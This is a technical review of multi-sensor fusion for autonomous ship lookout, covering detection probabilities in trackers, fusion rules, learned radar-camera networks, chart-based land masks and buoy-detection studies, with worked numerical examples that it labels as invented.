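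An invented example shows how this protects a track. Here r = 0.9 is split into 0.45 for a vessel that the camera can detect and 0.45 for one hidden from it, leaving 0.1 for no vessel. Repeated camera misses reduce the first 0.45 but not the second, so r can't fall below 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, if visibility doesn't change. This limit depends heavily on the designer's starting assumption about how many vessels are hidden, and drops to 0.31 if only one existing vessel in twenty is. False radar tracks are protected too, because an empty camera image is no longer strong evidence against a track caused by a wave echo.

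### The Stone Soup experiment

In *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, Larsen and Mathiassen (2026) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment measured how much a wrong detection probability can degrade tracking. The standard interfaces of Stone Soup, an open-source tracking framework, apply one detection probability everywhere. The researchers added a component that lets both the detection probability and the density of false detections vary with where the object is and what the sensor can cover.

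The data came from an uncrewed boat with a radar and a lidar but no camera. The radar updated 0.8 times a second, covered 50 to 1,612 metres and had a 65-degree blind sector astern. The lidar updated 10 times a second but detected objects reliably only to 50 metres, and not at all beyond 80. Satellite positioning equipment on the boat and on the other moving vessels recorded their true positions. In the first sequence, three vessels moved at various distances, and one came within about 30 metres of the boat. In the second, the boat sailed about 30 metres from a cooperating craft while other vessels manoeuvred farther off.

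The main tracker, GM-PHD, keeps a weight for each possible object, much like r. With uniform settings, P was 0.4 for both sensors at every distance. About 12 lidar updates arrived between radar updates, and each one that missed a vessel 500 metres away multiplied the vessel's weight by 0.6, so 12 misses left only 0.2% of it. With context-dependent settings, P for the lidar was 0.95 up to 50 metres, 0.2 from 50 to 80 metres and zero beyond that, so lidar misses did not affect the weights of vessels beyond 80 metres.

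In the table, HOTA combines how well a tracker detects and locates objects with how consistently it tells them apart, and higher is better. GOSPA combines position errors with missed and false objects, and lower is better.

| Tracker | HOTA, first sequence | HOTA, second sequence | HOTA, both | GOSPA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM-PHD, radar only | 85.6 | 63.0 | 74.3 | 32.7 |
| GM-PHD, both sensors, uniform settings | 10.1 | 57.3 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
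| JPDA, both sensors, uniform settings | 71.2 | 64.3 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| GM-PHD, context-dependent P | 89.5 | 71.4 | 80.1 | 29.4 |
| GM-PHD, context-dependent P and false-detection density | 89.7 | 73.5 | 81.4 | 27.1 |

Adding the lidar with uniform settings reduced the first-sequence score from 85.6 to 10.1. With context-dependent P, the same lidar data raised it to 89.5. JPDA, a tracker that starts and deletes tracks by counting, was less affected, but only because the researchers let it keep a track through up to 30 missed updates, which also made it keep false lidar tracks.

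The evidence comes from two recordings, and the researchers wrote the sensors' known ranges into the model. They report that the improvement came without more false tracks, but their results table has no separate count of them.

The mechanism should carry over to cameras, which, like the lidar, update much faster than radar and miss many objects that radar detects. The gain may be larger or smaller, because the lidar was limited by distance, whereas a camera detector's P also depends on light, fog, contrast and object size. Some of what affects P can be measured. *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction*, a study from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, suggests that checking for a partly blocked view can reduce the consequences of detector faults. A tracker could use such a check to lower P for the blocked part of the image.

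A boat unlike any in the training images is a harder problem. In clear daylight with a clean lens, every measurable condition would indicate a high P, yet the detector might miss the boat in every image. A tracker that relied on those conditions would then count each miss as evidence against the radar track. Larsen and Mathiassen say their component could also accept learned or target-dependent models, but such a model would need examples of the boats that the detector misses.

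### Accepting any report, requiring two, or voting

A designer can also use fixed rules. The simplest treats an object as real if any channel reports it (an OR rule). A stricter rule requires both camera and radar to report it (an AND rule), and a voting rule requires a set number of channels to report it, such as two out of three.

In this invented example, the camera misses 10% of vessels, radar misses 20%, and AIS misses 5% of the vessels that carry it. In empty water, the camera raises a false alarm on 5% of approaches, radar on 2% and AIS on 1%. The example assumes the channels' errors are independent.

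| Rule | Misses, vessel with AIS | Misses, boat without AIS | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 0.1% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Two of the three | 3.3% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Both camera and radar | 28% | 28% | 0.1% |

Accepting any report misses the fewest vessels, but would make the ship react when nothing is there on almost 8 approaches in 100. Requiring both camera and radar to report a vessel nearly eliminates false alarms, but the ship then misses the vessel if either one fails. Under that rule, radar can't make up for the camera's misses, and the ship misses more vessels than it would with the camera alone.

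Voting looks like a good compromise for ships with AIS. But AIS cannot report a boat that doesn't carry it, so both the camera and radar must detect such a boat, and its miss rate rises to 28%. A voting rule should therefore count only the channels that could have reported the object. The first rule, accepting any report, misses 2% of boats without AIS if camera and radar misses are independent, but would miss 10% if radar missed every boat that the camera missed.

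When *NavEYE* combines AIS and radar and only one of them has a continuous track, it outputs that track. *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking* (2021) tested a probabilistic tracker on 7.5 hours of data from two radars and AIS. The tracker used a P of 0.8 for the radars and required an existence probability of 0.99 for confirmation. It could still follow ships that sent no AIS reports.

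The same trade-off arises within a single channel. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) compares two settings of a JIPDA tracker on coastal radar data. The tracker produced many short-lived false tracks with a low detection threshold and missed vessels with a high one. The paper's own method avoids using a single threshold for weak and strong echoes by following a vessel with one filter while its echo is weak and switching to another when the echo grows stronger.

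The ship could also use one sensor at a time. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) describes a shore-based system that estimates how much each sensor would reduce the uncertainty in a boat's position, then updates the track with the more informative one. In a test with one boat, this balanced accuracy and continuity well. But it is a poor way to back up a detector, because the tracker never checks the chosen sensor's measurement against the other's.

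### Weighing a missed hazard against a false alarm

Fixed rules ignore the fact that a collision is much worse than an unnecessary turn. If ignoring a real object costs M and reacting to a false one costs F, reacting has the lower expected cost when

rM > (1 − r)F, or r > F/(F + M).

If a collision is 100 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily (an invented ratio), the ship should slow down whenever r exceeds about 0.01. Almost any new track would exceed that threshold, so a ship that always followed this rule would slow down for every patch of rough water.

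The formula leaves out the option of waiting. At three nautical miles, the ferry from the earlier example can collect evidence for 20 seconds at almost no risk, because it still has nearly ten minutes. Close to the last point at which it can turn safely, it should act on the same track at a much lower r. A sensible rule would therefore lower the threshold as time runs out, and start with minor responses such as pointing a camera at the spot.

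Unnecessary manoeuvres can also be dangerous. In some crossing encounters, the collision regulations require one vessel to hold its course and speed so that the other can go around it. If that vessel stops for a false track, it disrupts the other vessel's manoeuvre. Helgesen and colleagues acknowledge that milliAmpere 2 did not apply these rules and should not have manoeuvred for boats approaching from its port side.

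### From a doubtful track to a manoeuvre

The milliAmpere 2 paper gives a complete set of rules, from detection to manoeuvre. A measurement that fits no existing track starts a preliminary one with r = 0.2. The tracker confirms the track when r exceeds 0.9 and deletes it when r falls below 0.1 or the uncertainty in its position exceeds 50 metres. The collision-avoidance system considers only confirmed tracks. It keeps the ferry on a fixed path and changes its speed, stopping it if necessary. The ferry had used the same thresholds during several weeks of public trials with lidar and radar.

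In December 2022, in poor light and snow, the researchers tested these rules with cameras alone on six canal crossings in Trondheim. On each crossing, a six-metre boat got in the ferry's way and the ferry avoided it. But on one crossing, a false track made the ferry stop briefly before docking. On another, the boat came out from under a bridge less than 50 metres away, and the ferry set off towards it because the tracker had not yet confirmed it. The ferry stopped when the boat was about 20 metres away.

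The network carrying the camera images was overloaded and dropped about 40% of them, which made the tracker delete some new tracks too early. A new track starts with a 0.2 probability of being real and is deleted if that falls below 0.1. One miss is enough to delete it if the tracker assumes a detection probability above 0.56. A tracker should not count a dropped image as a miss, because an image that never arrived is not evidence that the water is empty.

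These thresholds suit a ferry that moves at 3 knots, can stop almost at once and receives several images a second. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only as a short wait for more evidence, because as a rule for weighing harms it would treat a false alarm as nine times as bad as a collision. A faster ship travels farther during the same wait, covering 93 metres in 10 seconds at 18 knots.

With the same thresholds, a tracker could keep losing a fishing boat that returns an echo on one antenna turn in four, even with the correct P of 0.25. The first echo starts a track at r = 0.2. Three misses then multiply the odds by 0.75 each time and bring r down to 0.095, so the tracker deletes the track just before the next echo starts a new one. If one thermal-camera detection quadrupled the odds (an invented figure), r would be 0.30 after the same three misses and the track would survive. The detection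 can help only if the camera can contribute to preliminary tracks. If each channel had to confirm its own track before the software compared them, neither might ever report the boat.

Slowing down gives the ship more time to collect evidence. A ship one nautical mile from a doubtful object reaches it in 3 minutes 20 seconds at 18 knots and in 10 minutes at 6 knots. A large ship loses speed slowly, so it has to start braking early, while r is still low.

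The system can also call an operator, on board or ashore. A useful trigger would be a track that stays between the deletion and confirmation thresholds while the ship closes on it. The operator needs the thermal image and the raw radar echoes, because a display of confirmed tracks would omit the object. The call must come early enough for the operator to understand the situation and act, but an operator who gets several false alarms an hour from waves may stop treating calls as urgent. If neither camera nor radar detects an object, they do not disagree, so nothing prompts the ship to slow down or call an operator.

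## Neural networks that fuse radar and camera data directly

In late fusion, software detects objects in each channel separately and then compares the results, so it misses a boat that is too faint to detect in any single channel. Learned fusion feeds data from several channels into one neural network, which combines the data before reporting any objects. This may reveal the faint boat, but a radar that feeds the network is no longer a separate check on it.

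### How one network combines several sensors

Most designs work in four steps:

1. An encoder for each sensor turns its images or scans into a grid of features. Each feature is a list of numbers summarising one patch of the data.
2. The network lines up the grids. It either projects radar points into the camera image or converts everything to a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings with the ship at the centre.
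3. It combines the features that belong to the same place.
4. A decoder turns the combined features into boxes around objects, or into a map that marks boats, buoys and land.

Training can adjust these steps together, so each encoder learns to keep the details that improve the final result. In late fusion, the camera detector usually learns from images alone.

Radar and lidar measure range, so their data are easy to place on a map. But the network has to learn where each part of a camera image belongs on the map.

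The simplest way to combine features is concatenation, which joins the two sensors' lists of numbers end to end. If the camera supplies 64 numbers for a place and the radar supplies 3, the next layer receives 67 and learns how much weight to give each. The camera and radar grids must be well aligned, because concatenation joins whatever they hold at the same place.

Cross-attention is more flexible. Each square of the map has a query, a list of numbers that the network compares with a key, a similar list attached to every sensor feature. The comparison gives each feature a score:

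score = q·k / √d

where q is the query, k is the key, q·k is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and d is the length of each list. The network then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of feature i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ)

and gives the map square the weighted average of the features. Three features with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network learns how to form the queries and keys, so it can draw mainly on a thermal image for one square and on lidar for another. A query can also stand for a charted buoy instead of a map square.

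### A bird's-eye view from a tug

Dagdilelis, Grigoriadis and Galeazzi (2025), in *Multimodal and Multiview Deep Fusion for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, trained a cross-attention network on six hours of daytime data from the tug *Balder* in Aalborg, Denmark. In operation, the network uses visible-light images, thermal images and lidar scans, but no radar or chart data. The researchers used charts and an X-band radar only to make the maps that the network learned to reproduce, although the paper's related-work section lists charts among the sources that the method integrates.

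Software shrinks both kinds of camera image to 480 by 224 pixels, and one encoder processes them all. For the lidar, software divides the sea surface into squares and records the mean, variance, maximum and minimum height of the points in each. A second encoder processes these values. The network tags each feature with the direction it came from.

The map covers 600 by 600 metres and has 625 queries, one for each 24-metre square. Each query searches the features from all the sensors. The network then corrects for the ship's movement and combines maps from three moments, five seconds apart. The decoder increases the map's resolution to 3 metres and estimates how likely each 3-metre square is to contain a boat, a buoy, water, shoreline or land. To make the network less dependent on any one sensor, the researchers blacked out one or more sensors at random during training.

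The table shows the intersection over union of the predicted and true maps. This is the area that both maps mark as a given class, divided by the area that at least one of them marks as that class.

| Inputs | Boat | Buoy | Water | Shoreline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light cameras | 11% | 30% | 70% | 22% |
| With thermal cameras | 13% | 32% | 78% | 23% |
| With thermal cameras and lidar | 15% | 34% | 80% | 26% |
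| All three, at three moments | 17% | 36% | 85% | 27% |
| All three, corrected for ship's movement | 17% | 37% | 91% | 31% |

The 17% score measures how much the boats drawn by the network overlap the real ones, not the share of boats it finds. A 12-metre boat is only about four map squares long, and if the network draws it at the right size but six metres too far forward, the overlap is only 33%. Dagdilelis and colleagues do not report the number of boats the network missed altogether, which matters more for avoiding collisions.

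Removing the lidar lowers the boat score by two percentage points, and removing the thermal cameras as well lowers it by another two. These differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. The thermal cameras would probably matter more at night, but all the data came from daytime. The abstract mentions challenging weather, but the scores are not broken down by weather. The study also has no late-fusion baseline and no test of the full network with a failed or degraded sensor.

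The map extends only 300 metres ahead, which a ship at 18 knots covers in 32 seconds. That range may suit a tug in harbour, but it would not reach the unlit fishing boat three miles from the ferry.

The training maps could also omit some boats. To mark moving vessels, the researchers looked for radar echoes over charted water, then checked the camera images to confirm that each echo came from a real vessel. A boat therefore had to show up on both radar and camera to be marked, as under the AND rule. Any boat too faint for one of them would appear on the map as open water, and the network would learn to label it that way.

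### A network for rotating marine radar

Bosma feeds radar data into the neural network in *GaussianFusion++*, a thesis written at Delft University of Technology with the company RH Marine. The data came from a 7.9-metre cruise vessel in Pohang, South Korea, with a rotating radar that covered 1,655 metres and turned about once a second. Bosma labelled 991 ships, buoys, bridge pillars and other obstacles in 258 pairs of camera and radar images, using 206 pairs for training and 52 for testing.

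The simpler of the thesis's two designs, GaussianFusion, works as follows:

1. A camera detector finds the centre of each object in the image and estimates its distance from its appearance.
2. The software marks out a wedge of sea around that estimate and collects the radar points inside it.
3. It gives each point a weight that falls with distance from the estimate:

   w = exp(−½[((x − μₓ)/σₓ)² + ((z − μ_z)/σ_z)²])

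   where x is the point's horizontal position in the image, z is its distance from the ship, each μ is the camera's estimate, and each σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It averages the points by weight to get one artificial radar point, whose distance it adds to the image features by concatenation.
5. The final layers refine the object's distance, size, orientation and speed.

CenterFusion, an earlier network for road vehicles, uses only the nearest radar point in the wedge. In a hypothetical example, a boat is 210 metres away, the camera estimates 200 metres, and a wave in the same direction returns an echo from 150 metres. CenterFusion would use the wave's distance of 150 metres. GaussianFusion, with a σ of 30 metres for distance, would estimate 197 metres.

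But if the camera had estimated 150 metres, GaussianFusion would get 157, even though the radar had correctly measured the boat at 210. The camera's estimate determines which echo the software uses, so the radar cannot correct a large camera error. And if the camera detector misses the boat, the software doesn't mark out a wedge or use the boat's echo.

The more elaborate design, GaussianFusion++, also adds radar data to the image at the start and uses a small extra network to learn the centre and spread of the weighting from the radar points. The added radar data could in principle help it find a boat that is faint in the image, but Bosma does not test this, and the camera's estimate still determines the wedge.

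The table compares the networks using a wedge that grows with distance. The detection score is again mean average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and covers only the boxes in the camera image. The position errors are averaged over detected objects only, so missed boats do not affect them.

| Network | Detection score | Error, under 100 m | Error, 100–250 m | Error, over 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
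| CenterFusion | 0.41 | 14 m | 27 m | 76 m |
| GaussianFusion | 0.39 | 14 m | 28 m | 71 m |
| CenterFusion++ | 0.40 | 10 m | 29 m | 50 m |
| GaussianFusion++ | 0.42 | 13 m | 26 m | 70 m |
| GaussianFusion++, points processed jointly | 0.46 | 10 m | 33 m | 65 m |

The last version has the highest detection score, but its lead may be due to chance. It beats the ordinary GaussianFusion++ by 0.036. In another experiment, two training runs of GaussianFusion++ with identical settings varied by 0.047 on either side of their mean. At its best confidence threshold, the last version reached 0.83 on the F1 score, which weights misses and false alarms equally. Bosma chose that threshold using the same 52 test pairs, so the score would probably be lower on a new voyage.

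The position errors beyond 250 metres are surprisingly large. IMO's limits for radar, 30 metres in range and one degree in bearing, amount to about 42 metres even at the edge of this radar's picture, and every network's average error was larger. The lidar used for labelling reached only 120 metres, so Bosma took the true positions of more distant objects from the same radar that fed the networks, which should have made the errors look smaller. The errors are probably large because the networks often relied on the wrong echoes or on the camera's poor distance estimates.

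Bosma compares only networks that use both sensors. Without a camera-only baseline, the results cannot show whether adding radar improved detection at all.

### WaterScenes and short-range radar

Much larger datasets exist for a different kind of radar. *WaterScenes* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) contains 54,120 sets of camera and radar data from rivers, lakes, canals and moats in Suzhou, China. A small uncrewed boat collected them by day and night, in sun, rain and snow. The researchers concluded that combining the sensors considerably improved accuracy and robustness, especially in poor light and weather.

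The boat carried a 4D millimetre-wave radar, a type also made for cars. The four dimensions are range, bearing, elevation and the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. The WaterScenes radar works at 77 GHz, with a wavelength of about 4 mm, and scans a 110-degree sector 15 times a second. Its range is only 200 metres, which a ship at 18 knots covers in 22 seconds. The rotating X-band radar on *Balder* reaches up to 20 nautical miles, but rotating marine radars normally measure only range and bearing.

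A network trained on one type of radar can't simply switch to the other, because it may have learned to separate boats from waves by their speed or height, which the rotating radar does not supply in each echo. A good result from WaterScenes is therefore evidence about small craft at close range, but little evidence of how well a ship's main radar would back up its cameras.

Shanliang Yao and Ryan Wen Liu worked on both WaterScenes and the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues. The survey describes 4D radar as usable in almost all weather, though heavy rain weakens its signal. The open problems it lists include three that are directly relevant to whether a fused network can find a small boat in fog: benchmarks for restricted visibility, small-object detection, and fusion that accounts for uncertainty.

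### Where learned fusion helps, and what it gives up

The best argument for learned fusion is that it can detect a boat that neither channel would report alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of a boat at a certain spot. A faint thermal patch is 8 times as likely if a boat is there as if it isn't, and a weak radar echo is 12 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the patch alone raises the probability to about 7% and the echo alone to about 11%. If each channel discards anything below 20%, late fusion receives nothing. Together, the two signals raise the probability to 49%, provided that their errors are independent. If a breaking wave could cause both signals, this figure would be too high.

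A late-fusion tracker can make much the same calculation if each channel passes on its weak detections with their scores. The benefit comes from combining weak evidence before discarding any of it, which doesn't require a neural network. A network could pick up subtler patterns, such as the shape of a wake together with the spread of an echo, but only if its training data include labelled examples of faint boats. The *Balder* maps exclude them by design. In WaterScenes, people first drew boxes around objects in the camera images, then gave radar points the class of the box around them, and experts corrected the results. A boat invisible in the image would have had no box to start from. Neither the *Balder* study nor the Delft thesis counts the boats that learned fusion finds but separate channels would miss.

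Learned fusion also needs more specialised data. For late fusion, engineers can train the camera detector on ordinary images, and the radar tracker needs no training. A fused network needs images and radar scans from the same moment, with the same objects labelled in both. The survey *Multi-Modal Perception and Fusion for Maritime Autonomy* (2025), a preprint, identifies the shortage of labelled marine radar data as an obstacle. Bosma partly got around this shortage by first training the camera part on a separate set of 5,624 ship images, then gradually shifting the emphasis from finding objects in the image to locating them in space. Together, these steps raised CenterFusion's detection score from 0.14 to 0.42.

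In a late-fusion system, the radar tracker can keep working unchanged if the camera fails. A fused network processes both inputs together, so it may treat a black image as empty water unless its training covered that case. Blacking out inputs at random during training helps with a dead sensor. Bosma describes a similar method in CenterFusion++, which hides the colour image at random so that the network learns to use radar. Water on the lens is harder to handle because the camera still supplies a picture. Yao and colleagues recorded data with water drops on the lens and with lost radar connections, which could be used to test how networks handle these faults.

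Errors are easier to trace in late fusion. After a near miss, an investigator can check whether the camera detector marked the boat, whether the radar tracker had a track, and which rule deleted the track. A fused network makes no separate camera and radar decisions to check. Dagdilelis and colleagues display the attention weights over the camera images, which show where the network drew its information but not why it classified the water as empty. GaussianFusion is easier to inspect because an engineer can see how much weight each echo received.

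### Why the fused network needs backing of its own

A fused network is a learned component, like the camera detector, and its response to an unfamiliar boat is equally hard to predict. If the training data come mostly from clear days, when cameras provide nearly all the useful information, the network may learn to give radar little weight. It could then ignore a strong echo when the camera shows nothing. A builder who has argued that radar makes up for the camera detector's misses would need new evidence for the fused network.

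Checking the network's output against a radar track is also a weaker test than checking a camera box against it, because the same echo may have produced both the network's detection and the track. A tracker that treats them as independent would count that echo twice. In the simulation by Blom and colleagues, with the position error assumed earlier, a well-placed detection multiplied the odds of a real boat by about 14, so counting it twice would multiply them by about 200.

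If the ship keeps a separate radar tracker alongside the fused network, disagreement between the two remains useful. An object that the tracker follows but the network doesn't report is still a reason to slow down or call an operator. Replacing the tracker with the fused network removes that warning.

### Running a classical radar tracker beside the network

A hybrid design could send radar data both to the network and to a classical tracker that receives nothing from the network. The network could add objects or improve their positions, but it could not delete a radar track or lower its existence probability. The tracker could still follow a strong echo that the network missed, and the network might still detect a boat too faint for the tracker. However, the ship would have to handle false alarms from both, and a broken radar antenna would affect both.

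The closest thing to a documented hybrid is Bosma's plan for a network with "the potential to operate next to" RH Marine's collision avoidance system. Bosma tested the network only on recorded data, and the thesis describes no installation on a ship and no rules for settling disagreements between the network and the collision avoidance system. The *Balder* network uses no radar in operation, so adding it would not change a ship's radar tracker, and Dagdilelis and colleagues suggest that its maps could help diagnose radar faults. They do not run a radar tracker beside it, or say what the tug should do if radar tracks a vessel where the network's map shows open water.

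## Charts as a source of expectations and as a check on the camera

Software can use a chart entry as a prior before detection, searching harder for a buoy where the chart shows one or ignoring radar echoes from places where the chart shows land. It can also use the entry as a check after detection, by running the camera detector without chart data and comparing its boxes with the charted objects. An entry used as a prior cannot also serve as a separate check, just as radar data cannot separately check a fused network that uses them.

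A chart entry is a weaker check on the camera when the detector has also used that entry to decide where to look for an object. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buoy has drifted away but is still on the chart. A detector that does not use the chart mistakes a wave crest for the buoy on 1% of approaches. A second detector, which lowers its confidence threshold at charted positions to find faint buoys, falsely reports the buoy on 10%. Each false detection matches the chart, so the second detector conceals the missing buoy ten times as often.

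Bayes' rule also shows that the chart's evidence should be counted only once. Suppose a chart entry makes a buoy 95% likely, which is odds of 19 to 1. If a detector aided by the chart marks a real buoy 90% of the time and an empty spot 10% of the time, a box multiplies the odds by 9, to 171 to 1. Counting the box's agreement with the chart as further evidence would multiply them by 19 again, to more than 3,000 to 1, without any new measurement. To use the chart both to aid the detector and to check the camera, a ship can run the detector with and without the chart, and compare only the boxes from the unaided run with the chart.

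### Land masks

Echoes from shores and quays can swamp a tracker with false tracks, so many systems remove them with a land mask:

1. Software takes the land areas from the chart and widens them by a margin.
2. Using the ship's position and heading, it places each radar or camera detection on the chart.
3. It discards every detection inside the widened area before the tracker receives it.

The mask is the strongest possible prior because it sets the probability of a boat in the masked area to zero, and no number of detections can raise that probability.

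The land mask includes a margin along the shore to allow for errors in the charted coastline, the ship's position and the sensors. At one nautical mile, a margin that allowed only for IMO's limit on radar bearing error could hide every kayak and small boat within 32 metres of the shore. Camera detections would need a wider margin, because a one-pixel error at that distance could make a boat near a beach appear to be on land.

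*Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues, 2025) compared maps for a lidar tracker on an autonomous ferry prototype near a dock. In a scene with six real targets, the tracker produced 33 tracks without a map. With a basic map it still produced 22, because the map lacked some structures that the lidar detected. The paper calls this map an ENC, but its data came from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. A more detailed map with a two-metre margin removed the echoes from land, but it also removed some boats entirely and delayed the detection of a kayak leaving the dock.

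To solve this, the researchers mapped the dock precisely and left out the margin. They divided the area into half-metre squares and added a square to the map if the lidar hit it in at least 40% of scans over five seconds and the camera detector never marked it as part of a vessel. When they built the map without the camera detector, it included three docked boats. With the finished map, the tracker followed the kayak while it was still beside the dock. Some other recordings still had false tracks, in places the mapping run had not covered well.

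This method has a drawback on a ship that uses lidar to back up its cameras. If the camera detector misses a moored boat throughout the mapping, the boat can enter the map as part of the dock. The mask will then delete the boat's lidar points on later visits, so a single camera error would affect both sensors. Dalhaug and colleagues also encountered the opposite error. A standard detector repeatedly marked a floating dock as boats, with confidence scores of up to 80%, until they retrained it with their own images.

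Other masks can also hide boats. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) groups neighbouring radar echoes into patches and treats a whole patch as land if any part of it touches charted land. The paper describes this as conservative, which is true for avoiding walls, but a boat whose echo merges with the echo from a river wall is also treated as land. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* calculates its mask from the median of past radar recordings instead of a chart, so a vessel that occupied the same berth in most of those recordings could become part of the mask.

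A map from the wrong date can also put real vessels on land. *EnvShip* (2026), a framework for predicting vessel movements, compares recorded AIS tracks with OpenStreetMap coastlines. It flags a track if any point is more than 30 metres inland or if at least three consecutive points are inland. It flagged 1.1% of the 330,000 tracks in one set and 7.2% of the 106,857 in another. The paper attributes these to piers, breakwaters and reclaimed land built after the vessels had passed, though errors in the AIS positions could explain some of them. On a ship, the chart is usually older than the sensor data. If the system discards detections on charted land, a new pier missing from the chart would cause false tracks, and real vessels would be discarded where a pier had been removed or a new basin dug.

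A safer design keeps detections near land but requires more evidence before confirming a track from them. The component that Larsen and Mathiassen added to Stone Soup can do this by using a higher assumed density of false detections near land.

Charted buoys create the same danger in open water, because software that dismisses everything near a charted buoy as the buoy itself will miss a small boat fishing beside it. Each chart entry should account for at most one object, and a match should only label that object, never delete it. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) assumes that stationary radar targets are buoys and uses them as landmarks to check the ship's own position. A lookout system that made this assumption could mistake the stopped fishing boat in the ferry's path for a buoy.

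### The Fusion Transformer

The chart can also help a network find buoys in an image. Kreis and Kiefer (2025), in *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision*, adapted DETR, a detector that normally starts with a fixed set of learned queries, each of which can find one object. Their Fusion Transformer replaces them with charted buoys:

1. Software selects the charted buoys that may be in view. It sets generous limits because the ship's position, its heading or the chart may be wrong.
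2. A small network converts each buoy's distance and bearing from the camera into a query.
3. Through cross-attention, each query gathers information from the parts of the image where its buoy is likely to be.
4. The network returns a box for each buoy and a score for whether the buoy is visible.

Because each box belongs to a chart entry from the start, the network needs no separate matching step, but comparing the boxes with the chart afterwards would be circular.

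Kreis and Kiefer recorded 47 videos from rented boats on the east coast of the United States and trained the network on 6,257 images. They added random errors to the distances and bearings during training. The table compares two versions of the network with two methods that run an ordinary detector and then match its boxes to the chart. Precision is the share of reported buoys that are correct, recall is the share of labelled buoys found, and F1 combines the two.

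| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray casting, then matching | 0.440 | 0.675 | 0.533 |
| Learned distance estimation, then matching | 0.826 | 0.890 | 0.857 |
| Fusion Transformer based on DETR | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| Fusion Transformer based on RT-DETR, a faster detector | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.893 |

Ray casting calculates each buoy's position from the camera's tilt, so small errors in pitch spoil its matches. The better Fusion Transformer had a higher F1 than distance estimation because its precision was higher, but distance estimation found slightly more of the buoys and did best on distant ones.

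The test images all came from one video sequence, in which neighbouring frames look similar, so the lead of 0.036 may not hold on another voyage. The other two methods also used the chart for matching, so the comparison does not show whether the chart helped the network detect buoys that a detector without a chart would miss.

In a scene with many buoys, only a few of which were on the chart, the Fusion Transformer matched the charted buoys correctly and did not mark the others. Kreis and Kiefer intended this. They left uncharted buoys unlabelled and treated them as negatives, which trained the network not to mark them. The network also has no output for an uncharted buoy or a boat, because every output belongs to a charted buoy. This suits a display that labels navigation marks, but a ship using the network for lookout would also need an ordinary detector.

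### The 2026 MaCVi challenge

Kiefer and the other organisers of the *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* set a competition on the same task. They gave teams 4,285 training images and 904 validation images, and kept 924 test images private. The overall score is the average of F1 and the mean overlap between predicted and true boxes. The organisers' baseline was a Fusion Transformer.

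The winning team, from HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering, estimated the skyline to correct for roll and calculated where each charted buoy should appear in the image. It then ran a detector on the whole image and on those regions, matched the detected boxes to the charted buoys using the Hungarian algorithm, and discarded doubtful matches.

*Improved Vision-to-Chart Buoy Association with Learned World-to-Image Projection* (Carrillo-Perez, 2026) came second with a smaller change to the baseline. A separate network learned to predict where a buoy would meet the water in the image from the buoy's charted distance and bearing and the ship's pitch, roll and heading. The main network received this point as part of the query. In images 960 pixels wide, the median prediction error was 18.4 pixels, and one prediction in ten was off by more than 59 pixels.

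| Entry, on the test images | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD Korea Shipbuilding | 0.925 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.765 |
| Carrillo-Perez | 0.856 | 0.760 | 0.806 | 0.739 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.314 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.333 |

The winner's overall score fell from 0.885 on the validation images to 0.765 on the test images. Carrillo-Perez's score fell only from 0.746 to 0.739, so the winner's drop was probably due more to tuning to the validation images than to a harder test.

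The baseline was also much weaker than it needed to be. It scored 0.317 on the validation images, but the same architecture reached 0.719 when Carrillo-Perez retrained it. Adding the predicted image point raised the score to 0.746. Most of the second-place entry's lead over the baseline therefore came from better training, and the new use of the chart added less than 0.03. Carrillo-Perez warns that waves and spray can hide a buoy's waterline, which would make the method less reliable in rough seas.

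Even with the chart showing where to look, the two leading entries missed or mismatched 31% and 24% of the labelled buoys. If a ship's detector performed similarly, failing to detect one charted buoy would be weak evidence that anything was wrong.

### How accurate and current the chart is

A proposed edition of the International Hydrographic Organization's survey standard (IHO, 2024) sets limits on position errors for five survey categories, called orders. Surveyed positions should be within these limits 95% of the time. Order 2 is for areas where a general description of the sea floor is enough, and Exclusive Order is for areas where ships have the least room for error.

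| Charted object | Order 2 | Orders 1b, 1a and Special | Exclusive Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buoys and other floating objects | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m |
| Fixed navigation aids | 5 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Coastline | 10 m | 10 m | 5 m |

A buoy also moves around its anchor with wind and current, so surveyors record its average position. In NavEYE's camera, a 10-metre sideways error is about 8 pixels at one nautical mile but 157 pixels at 100 metres. This is why wrongly charted buoys caused the most trouble at close range, as Kreis and Kiefer found. A search area wide enough for such errors may also contain a boat.

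These limits apply to new surveys, but a chart may also contain older data. Teledyne CARIS's *Accuracy of data* describes a record that an ENC can include, which gives the overall accuracy for an area, allowing for the source, the chart scale and digitising errors. Software could use this figure to set the size of the search area. The better-known zones of confidence grade a chart's depth data, so they are a poor guide to a buoy's position.

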